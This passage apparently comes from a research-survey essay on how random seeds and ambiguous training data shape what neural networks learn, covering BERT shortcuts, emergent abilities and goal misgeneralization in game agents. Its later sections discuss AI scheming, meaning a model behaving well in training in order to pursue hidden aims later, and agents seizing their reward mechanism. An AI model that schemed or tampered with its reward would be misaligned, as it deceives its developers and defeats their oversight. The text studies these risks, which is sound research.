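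They located the stages using the local learning coefficient, without looking at what the model had learned. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights fit equally well. It describes the region of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly like ε^k, where k is the coefficient. In the original tomato network, the region is a strip around the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. Only its width shrinks, in proportion to √ε, so k is ½. Adding ripe green tomatoes to the data leaves a single best point, so the region shrinks in both directions and k rises to 1. A low coefficient thus means that the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss much.

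Hoogland and colleagues estimated k throughout training and placed a boundary between stages wherever the estimate briefly levelled off. This gave five stages, most of which coincided with a clear change in the model's behaviour or internal structure.

Their proposed trigger comes from Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible settings of the weights by how well they fit the data. After n examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of approximately

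nL + k log n

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and k = 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and k = 50. The simpler region is favored until n reaches about 42,600, when the more accurate one abruptly replaces it. On this account, a stage begins when there is enough data for a small gain in accuracy to outweigh the extra complexity.

But gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, and Hoogland and colleagues treat the link as an analogy that nobody yet fully understands. In some of their stages k fell, and the trade-off between these two terms would not make it fall as n grows. Part of the order may have a simpler cause. An induction head uses information from a previous-token head, so it would be hard for the two to form in reverse order, whatever the seed.

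The stages recur with other seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four runs of the same small model and finds that the stage boundaries differed only slightly. The models' large-scale organisation was also similar, but one internal feature developed differently in two of the four.

The same function can also form in different places from one training run to the next. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) traces how the smallest Pythia models learn to work out the meaning of ambiguous words. Their performance improved along very similar curves in every seed, but the attention head that attended most strongly to the clarifying word was in the third layer in about half the seeds and in the fourth in the rest.

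In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), models of the same size went through shared phases whether their text came in random order or in another order, such as by word frequency, but they spent different amounts of time in each phase. The paper's method makes shared phases easier to find because it fits one five-state description to all the runs together. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) finds that two model families, Pythia and OLMo 3, both learned word forms and grammar before stable meanings. It leaves the effect of the starting weights to future work.

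### What a steady average can hide

A language model's loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, so it can be highly repeatable even when a particular ability is not. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 100,000, and a model with the ability gives those tokens a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.01. Its loss on each of them is lower by ln 50, or about 3.9, but its average loss is lower by only about 0.00004. If the average loss is around 2, nobody would notice the difference on a loss curve. Two models trained with different seeds could therefore both follow the scaling law even if only one of them had the ability.

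A behaviour can repeat across runs even if nobody intended it. In the Pythia models, a strong preference for male words appeared between steps 100 and 1,000, at about the time the models learned grammatical gender. They were learning to predict text, and text can contain such patterns. As with twin runs, agreement between seeds doesn't show how much of a behaviour is due to the objective, because the runs also share their data, design and learning rate.

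### Models trained only once

Direct evidence of repeatability is scarcer for larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at models with 410 million weights because of the cost. They mention that other researchers trained ten models of the Llama-2 design, each with 7 billion weights, from different seeds, but the intermediate checkpoints are not public. Bergsma and colleagues write that opportunities for direct experiments disappear at the largest scales.

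Scaling laws are indirect evidence that the seed does not change a large model's loss by much. If it did, single runs at different sizes would scatter instead of lying close to a smooth curve. So there is good reason to expect a second run of a large model to reach nearly the same loss, provided that it avoids failures like those of the two Pythia outliers. Scaling laws are much weaker evidence that the second model would have the same abilities, or respond in the same way to inputs that were not in its training data.

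## Runs that score alike in training and differ on new inputs

Two training runs can have identical loss curves and still produce networks that give opposite answers on new inputs, even if the training isn't chaotic. A variation on the tomato network shows this. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example x₁ = x₂ = x, and the correct output is x. If x² averages 1 over the training data, the loss is again ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so gradient descent never changes w₁ − w₂.

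Suppose one run starts at (0.3, −0.1) and another at (−0.1, 0.3). Both begin with a loss of 0.32, and their losses stay equal at every step. The first run ends at (0.7, 0.3) and the second at (0.3, 0.7). On the input (1, −1), the first network outputs 0.4 and the second −0.4.

Testing on held-back data would not reveal the disagreement, because those examples also have x₁ = x₂.

A small penalty on large weights removes the difference. Developers often add a term such as ½c(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, where c is a small number. Each step then multiplies w₁ − w₂ by 1 − ηc. With c = 0.01, both runs eventually end near (0.4975, 0.4975) and output 0 on (1, −1). At η = 0.1, the loss levels off within about 30 steps, but the difference between the weights halves only about every 700 steps. A developer who stopped training when the loss leveled off would therefore still get two different networks.

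The form of the penalty matters too. Another common penalty uses the sum of the absolute values, |w₁| + |w₂|. That sum is 1 for both (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), so this penalty would leave the two runs almost as far apart as before.

The two networks trained with a penalty on squared weights agree with each other. But if the designers wanted the model to follow x₁ and ignore x₂, the correct output for (1, −1) is 1, and both networks are wrong.

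### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-back data. The problem also affects other kinds of models besides neural networks. One of the paper's examples is an epidemic forecast with two adjustable numbers, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average number of days D they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference.

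For example, β = 1.1 with D = 1 and β = 0.2 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day, but at the peak about 0.4 per cent of the population is infected in the first case and about 15 per cent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted this kind of model to simulated epidemics that followed its equations exactly, and the forecast still depended on the value of D used to start the fitting.

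Genetics has a real case like the two-weight model. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a predictor can use any one of them with similar results. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of such variants. The predictors were trained on data from British people and did about equally well on that population, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. A predictor's performance on the first group was only weakly related to its performance on the second (the rank correlation was 0.135).

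Models also fail on new inputs for what D'Amour and colleagues call structural reasons. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict cancer in the training data, so the objective favoured using them, and every run would probably have the same flaw. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a model without a given flaw would score just as well, and different runs can have different flaws.

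Retraining with new seeds is therefore a useful test. If the runs score alike on familiar inputs but differ on new ones, the procedure is underspecified. However, the test can miss cases. With the penalty on squared weights, every run of the two-weight model ends with the same weights, even though the training data allow many other answers on (1, −1).

### One hundred language models and a rule of grammar

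In the best-known early study of random seeds, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run used the same pre-trained weights, and the runs differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples.

The 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-back examples, and two networks gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of those examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested sentence pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent and averaged 19 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

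A network that treats shared words as a sign of implication gets all these pairs wrong. Most of the networks relied heavily on this shortcut, and the seed affected how heavily. The shortcut usually works on the training data, so the networks scored about the same on the ordinary test.

The seed made little difference on pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", where every network scored between 0 and 4 per cent. A developer who trained several networks and checked only whether they agreed would have missed this failure.

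*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues. They found that sorting the 100 networks by which valley of the loss they lay in gave essentially the same groups as sorting them by success on the shared-word sentences. Here, unlike in the tomato network, different behaviour on new inputs went with a loss barrier.

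### Photographs, eye scans and stereotypes

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other applications. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. Accuracy on heavily pixelated versions of those photographs averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

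They also tested the networks on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings. Pairs of networks disagreed on 51 per cent of these, compared with about 25 per cent of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because the networks got only 26 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs right. But accuracy also varied between networks more than it would if each network's mistakes were random. On ordinary photographs, accuracy varied no more than random mistakes would explain, which fits Jordan's finding that seeds barely change true accuracy there.

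More training data raised the average score but did not make runs more consistent. A larger image model, pretrained on a much bigger dataset, scored 46 per cent on photographs with very low contrast, compared with 9 per cent for ResNet-50. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across 30 fine-tuning runs, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease differed only in their random weights at the start of fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on images from familiar cameras. Two of the networks were equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed on the fifth. The test used only 287 images from the new camera, so it is better evidence that such differences exist than of their size.

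The seed can also affect how far a model relies on gender stereotypes, even when its task score barely changes. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The correlation between the networks' ratings and people's ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then tested whether each network rated sentences about a profession as closer to sentences about "a woman" or "a man", and compared the results with the share of workers in that profession who are women. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks.

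### Abilities that some runs never acquire

In these studies, scores on new inputs were often spread over a range. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found cases where the scores split into two groups. They trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks added the longer numbers well and others could hardly add them at all.

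As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. Someone who trained only one network at each size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough at a size that depended partly on luck. Size still mattered, because networks with a single layer never managed to add the longer numbers, even though they added numbers of familiar length perfectly.

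Giving no credit for an answer with one wrong digit can create an artificial split. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on each answer's worst digit, which changes smoothly, and still found two groups.

The researchers could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5, a family of pre-trained models, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

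When 10 per cent of the text consisted of test questions, the models with half a billion weights split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format. The other scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. But the distribution of overall training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak. On the same mixture, all the models with 1.5 billion weights scored about as well as guessing or better. The experiment shows that you can't always tell from a loss curve whether a model has learned something, but the two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format. The experiment also partly reset a model instead of pre-training it again, which is only a rough substitute.

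Zhao and colleagues tested which of two rules a network learns when its examples fit both. They trained transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?". A network can do this by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct in English, or by moving whichever auxiliary comes first. Given "The dog that can swim will bark", the first rule produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?" and the second produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?". No question in the training data separated the two rules, but the data included statements whose structure favoured one or the other.

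When 90 per cent of those statements favoured the correct rule, most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent on the new sentences, but some scored 0. Three-layer networks clustered around 70 per cent, so they followed neither rule consistently. The six-layer networks were more consistent, but the seed still determined which rule they followed. Some networks learned the wrong rule even when all the statements favoured the right one.

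### Why an ability can arrive at random

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for some of these splits. They checked when each of the 50 Pythia models first solved simple problems. In one problem, the model saw the numbers from 1 to 9, followed by 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9.

Some of the smaller models never managed this. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did, but at different points in training. In the run the team plotted, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

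The jump coincided with a change in attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a share of influence on the current prediction, and these shares are its attention pattern. To continue a repeated sequence, the model needs a sparse pattern, which concentrates on a few relevant tokens and ignores the rest. Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint just before the jump and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from just after it, leaving all the other weights unchanged. This recovered most of the ability. They had chosen the heads that made the most difference, but the experiment still shows that the earlier checkpoint was missing little except the right patterns.

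They used an artificial task to study why such patterns are hard to learn. The network sees 16 random bits and has to calculate new bits, each of which depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd number of 1s. Knowing any two of those three bits gives no information about the answer, so a head that has found only two of them predicts no better than one that has found none. The gradient therefore gives little guidance until the pattern is nearly complete. In the experiments, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell suddenly each time the network found another pattern. The order in which it found them depended on the seed.

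When the team pushed the attention heads towards the right bits, the network learned the task almost immediately. Without that help, and with 32 input bits, it learned almost no version of the task within 10,000 steps, except those where each answer depended on one bit or on all 32.

On this account, the seed affects when a network learns an ability, and some networks end up without it because training stopped too soon. Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average, so scale should close this kind of gap between runs. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from elementary tasks and models with under a billion weights.

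More training is less likely to help with the two grammar rules, because a network that moves the first auxiliary already gets every training question right and has no errors on those questions that would cause it to change. A network that has not yet learned to continue a sequence still makes training errors that it could reduce.

### Counting the networks that fit

If many networks fit the training data, a counting argument is one way to judge how likely training is to produce one that its designers would want. In the general form given by *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), the argument is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

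Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, uses this reasoning in a report on scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. He argues that a very wide range of goals could lead a model to scheme, and that all such models would earn a high reward. A model that earns the reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, which says that because there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone shows why training would avoid it.

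Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They consider a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. Nearly every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers to most of the other problems, so counting functions suggests that training should find a function that fails on new problems. In practice, trained networks do generalise.

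Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training in the same setting reached 98.5 per cent on new data, even though bad solutions lay close to its path. Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to assume that every function that fits the training data is equally likely.

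Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured how unequal the probabilities are. They trained networks on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then recorded their answers on 100 other images. Those 100 images can be labelled odd or even in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways, and such a network could in principle produce any of them while fitting the training data. If all were equally likely, the chance of three or fewer mistakes would be about one in 10²⁵. Over a million training runs, the networks averaged fewer than two mistakes, and a few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the results.

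They then asked whether gradient descent was responsible for this preference. They estimated what would happen if one picked weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data, using a mathematical approximation for very wide networks because drawing random weights until some fitted 10,000 images would take far too long. The same few tens of labellings were the most probable, with probabilities similar to those under gradient descent. So the preference comes mainly from how weights translate into functions. Some functions, which tend to be simple, correspond to vastly more settings of the weights than others.

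As an analogy, consider computer programs that are 100 bits long. Suppose a program must have particular values in 20 of those bits to compute one function, and in 60 to compute another. The first function leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ programs compute it, compared with 2⁴⁰ for the second. A program chosen at random is then about a trillion times more likely to compute the simpler function.

Defenders of counting arguments can accept all of this. In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, several commenters argue that one should count settings of the weights, or equivalently count simpler functions more heavily. Such a count correctly predicts that networks generalise. They think it still favours unwanted goals, because a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. Training would then not narrow down the goal, and most simple goals are not the one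 the designers intended.

One sceptical commenter asked what counting the options adds once they have different weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Another commenter replied that we can multiply the number of options by their probabilities. Both sides therefore need to know how strongly training favours each kind of network, which a count alone doesn't show.

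### Whether the simple function is the intended one

Mingard and colleagues took their 100 test images from the same collection as the training images. Their result is strong evidence that training greatly narrows the range of functions a network might learn, as measured on new inputs similar to the training data, but it does not show that the favoured functions give correct outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

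BERT's errors show that a preference for simple functions can lead to wrong answers. Checking whether two sentences share their words is simpler than working out who did what to whom, and it usually gives the right answer on the training data. All 100 networks made the same mistake on the passive sentences. A stronger preference for simple functions might have made them agree on the swapped sentences too, but on the wrong answer.

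It is also hard to predict which function a network will treat as simple. Most of the six-layer networks learned the correct rule, even though moving the first auxiliary looks easier. In the two-weight model, a penalty on squared weights favours equal weights, while a penalty on absolute values is the same for (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Each penalty implies a different idea of simplicity, and neither depends on what the designers want.

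Belrose and Pope argue that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalising in the way people want, since otherwise it would not be economically useful. One commenter gives the example of language models that learn to follow instructions mostly in English and then follow them in other languages. Such successes are evidence against the view that networks behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike their training data. But developers can test for the failures that would make a product useless and correct them with more data, so commercial success is weaker evidence about situations that nobody has tested.

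Belrose and Pope estimate the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The seed studies support neither such a low figure nor the claim that scheming is likely. They tested classifiers and small language models, none of which could plan to deceive their developers. Experiments on agents that learn unintended goals are more relevant, although those agents are simple too.

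Developers who know which behaviour they want can remove an ambiguity by adding data, such as examples of ripe green tomatoes for the tomato network. McCoy and colleagues likewise suggest training on a wider range of sentence structures. This works only for ambiguities that someone has noticed, and a good score on held-back data does not reveal the others.

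## Reinforcement learning experiments on which goal an agent learns

A classifier that has learned a shortcut gives a wrong label, but an agent can skillfully carry out a long series of actions toward the wrong goal. To study this, researchers train an agent to play a small game well using a correct reward, then change the scene to find out which goal it learned.

### How a reward changes a policy

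An agent's policy gives a probability to each action in each situation. In reinforcement learning the agent acts, the environment produces a reward, and training makes the actions that came before a high reward more likely. The simplest form of the update is

θ → θ + ηR∇log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and R is the reward that followed. Suppose that an agent can only go left or right, and that it goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). For a step to the right, the gradient is 1 − p. If θ = 0, then p = 0.5, and with a learning rate of 1 and a reward of 1, a single step to the right raises θ to 0.5 and p to 0.62. A step that earns nothing changes nothing.

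The reward appears only as a number that multiplies the update. The agent need not observe it, and the number does not indicate what earned it. Suppose θ is the sum of two weights, one that responds to a coin on the right and one that responds to open ground on the right. If every training level has both, each rewarded step raises both weights equally, as in the two-weight example.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define this situation in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Let U be the goal that training rewards and Ũ some other goal. A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and Ũ if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution of situations that training covers. Suppose also that in some new situation, every policy that is optimal for Ũ performs very badly as measured by U. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training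 method that may return any policy that is optimal in training may then return one that pursues Ũ in the new situation.

The proof is short because the method may return such a policy. It doesn't give the probability of this outcome, and it assumes that the method has no bias among policies that do equally well in training. Real methods are biased toward some of these policies, and only experiments can show which ones.

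### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin after training, the agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened with every random seed they tried.

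The coin still had some influence on the agents. They missed it less often than they would have if they could not see it and only bumped into it by chance.

When the team placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it, and doing so in more levels helped further. A little variety helped less in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. The team then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large. One likely reason is that heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese, so the habit did little harm to their performance.

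In a third game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Keys, the proxy in this game, were a means to the rewarded outcome, and agents came across them more often than they earned rewards, which probably made keys easier to learn about.

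Shah and colleagues found a case in which the misleading cue was another player. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training it learned to follow an expert partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, although doing so reduced its reward.

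Langosco and colleagues propose a test of whether these agents have goals or only repeat movements. It compares the probability that an agent was heading for some goal with the probability that it was following an arbitrary rule for what to do in each position. In a small grid world, the probability of the goal explanation was 0.9999 for a path that led reliably to the wrong place and 0.07 for one where the agent got stuck after its starting position changed. The calculation is too large for the video games, so the claim that agents pursued a goal there is based on watching them play.

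### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, apparently because it had learned to seek the target's colour rather than its shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They noticed that the original game shrank its pictures so much that lines vanished about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. After they corrected this, most of 100 agents with different seeds still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others still chose the gem.

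This happens because of how a computer stores colour. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, and the network receives the red and green parts of a picture as separate grids of numbers, so it can find a yellow line using either grid. Against a black background, an agent that relies on the red grid cannot see a green line, so it goes for the gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can see both objects, and the line has the familiar shape.

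To test this idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave agents a choice between a red and a green line on a black background. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Their choices between the two lines explained 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to a red line, so the colour grids are much of the explanation but not all of it.

These agents differed only in their seed, which here also set the training mazes. The seed changed which goal they pursued in new mazes, but most still navigated well. Some preferences were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

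The seed made no such difference in CoinRun, where all the agents ran to the right. Running to the right was probably much easier to learn than recognising a coin, whereas the red and green grids were about equally useful. Retraining with new seeds would therefore reveal the ambiguity about colour but not the one about the coin.

### Searching for levels that separate the goals

Moving the coin in a few training levels helps only if someone thinks to do it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training methods that look for such levels automatically.

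They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still score badly on the true goal. Suppose that 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing and that scores on every level run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible may therefore produce this agent.

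Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score. In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. An agent whose average regret is only 0.01 may have a regret of 1 on the distinguishing levels, so the adversary keeps choosing them until the agent changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average score is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the game's levels.

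Their experiments used three grid games similar to those of Langosco and colleagues. In the keys-and-chests game and a maze where the cheese usually lay in a corner, agents given ordinary training on randomly drawn levels pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent or more of training. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

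In the corner game, every regret-based method produced agents that sought the cheese when the share was 1 per cent, and some methods did so at lower shares. The strongest method kept a store of difficult levels, made small changes to them, and used a separate program to calculate the best possible score on each. It prevented misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

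Few real tasks have a program that can calculate the best possible score, so the more practical methods estimated it using the highest score achieved so far on each level. This estimate was poor in the keys-and-chests game because agents rarely achieved high scores by luck on levels with few chests. One regret-based method did worse than ordinary training in that game. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could find some only if its changes could create them.

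The approach also assumes that developers have a simulator broad enough to include situations where the goals lead to different behavior, and that the reward is correct in those situations. But they no longer have to notice each ambiguity themselves.

### What earlier training leaves behind

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a goal learned in one stage of training persists through the next. They trained 298 agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a second kind. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, running each pair 100 times and recording which object the agent reached first.

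The training rewards did not specify how to choose between most of these objects, but the choices were orderly. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score to every object, so that the higher-scoring object in a pair should usually win. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the winner in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Early goals could also block new ones. One agent learned to seek a different red object before it was trained on red crosses. It came to value red more, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. It could already earn much of the reward by going for red, so there was little pressure to learn the shape. Psychologists have found a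 similar effect in animals that learn to associate a signal with food.

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. In their model, each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of its colour's and shape's values. The chance of choosing an object is proportional to e^v, and reaching neither object has a value of 0. Simulated training adjusts the values until the rewarded object reaches a fixed level. Features differ in how fast their values change, and changing one feature's value can change others. The fitted strength was 8.9 for the cross shape, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls.

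If an agent trained only on red crosses is offered a blue cross and a red ring, the model with the published numbers predicts that the agent will reach the cross first in about 58 per cent of runs, the ring first in 9 per cent, and neither in 33 per cent.

Across all agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of the clear-cut pairs, compared with 77.3 per cent for a version that used only the last stage of training. The figures are 79.0 and 71.7 per cent when runs that reached neither object are excluded. Brown and Young calculated these percentages on the same data they used to fit the models, but overfitting is probably not a serious problem, because the full model's average error rose by only about 1 per cent on agents left out of the fit.

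A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, at 87.1 per cent. Order mattered mainly when the two targets shared a colour or shape. The agents' goals therefore depended on their past, but this is not a sign of chaos, because knowing that past made the agents easier to predict.

Each of these agents was trained with only one seed, so the study can't show how much luck affected the results. The model's accuracy suggests that luck did not dominate, but the work on colour grids is a reason to check. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour, whereas the original yellow-line agent followed colour. The preference seems to depend on how the game draws its objects and how the network processes them.

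### A learned objective or a set of habits

Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), argue that training may produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible plans and picks the one that scores best on an internal objective. Training might favour this design because one search procedure can handle many situations that would otherwise each need a separate learned response. But training rewards only behaviour, so the internal objective can be anything that leads to rewarded actions during training. The most worrying case is scheming, where the network earns reward to stop training from changing its objective.

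None of the experiments above establishes that this happens. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not show inner optimisation and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. A network could run right and jump at obstacles without comparing plans. Inner search could also cause trouble even with a correct objective. For example, a system that searched for accurate forecasts might choose self-fulfilling ones. Those who take the argument seriously can reply that small game-playing networks are the wrong place to look for inner search, since searching through plans is most useful in long and varied tasks.

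In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained agent doesn't seek reward by default, although people often speak as if it does. The update rule at the start of this section supports his argument, because the reward only sets how much the policy changes. An agent that gets a reward for picking up coins becomes more likely to pick up coins. It would learn to seek reward for its own sake only if some computation aimed at reward had led to rewarded actions.

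This matters for predictions about powerful AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites a result that an agent's best strategy for maximising reward, where feasible, is to take control of the reward mechanism and protect itself. Turner thinks training may never find this optimal strategy, because an agent that has never tampered with its reward has never had tampering reinforced.

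Two objections make Turner's claim less reassuring, though they don't refute it, because the claim is about what happens by default. First, a system that knows how developers train it could form a general plan of doing whatever earns a high score. That plan would earn reward in every task, while a particular habit earns it in only some, so varied training might strengthen the plan most. Second, some agents choose actions by predicting the reward for each and picking the highest, so predicted reward is their target by design.

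Hubinger and Turner both expect that an agent's goal may differ from its reward. They disagree mainly about whether the agent is likely to have a single objective that guides a search for plans or many tendencies triggered by different situations.

In one CoinRun experiment, the training method used a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward and so guides the updates to the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to these values. Langosco and colleagues then let agents pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going right, past the positions the critic valued most. The agents were following neither the coin nor the predicted reward, which fits Turner's account. But an inner objective of getting as far right as possible would produce the same behaviour.

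Brown and Young's results also fit both readings. The survival of early preferences looks like an accumulation of habits, while the consistent rankings look like the result of a single objective with several terms.

A better test would give an agent a new way to reach its usual target, using actions that had never led to reward. In CoinRun, an obstacle might block the way right, so that the agent could reach the right-hand end only through a door on the far left. An agent that searches for plans and can see what the door does should go left, while one that relies on habits should keep running into the obstacle. Researchers could test whether an agent seeks reward itself by giving one that understands its reward system a new way to raise its score without doing the task. If the agent used it without earlier reinforcement for doing so, that would count against Turner's default.

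Researchers can also look inside the agent. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. The agent solved a grid game where the target was always in the top right corner, and the tree showed that it had not learned to seek the target itself. Larger networks are much harder to read. Brown and Young cite Mini and colleagues (2023), who found circuits in a maze-solving network that seem to drive it towards its goals. If changing one such circuit redirected the agent's plans in every kind of situation, that would be strong evidence for a single inner objective.

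### From mazes to language models

Ambiguity between goals also arises outside small worlds. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts as feedback. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different answers on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, copying them earns more reward than judging the code correctly, so the objective is misspecified rather than ambiguous.

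Shah and colleagues also found a simple case in a language model. They showed it example conversations in which the model asks for the values of unknown quantities before working out a sum. When given a sum with no unknowns, it often asked a needless question.

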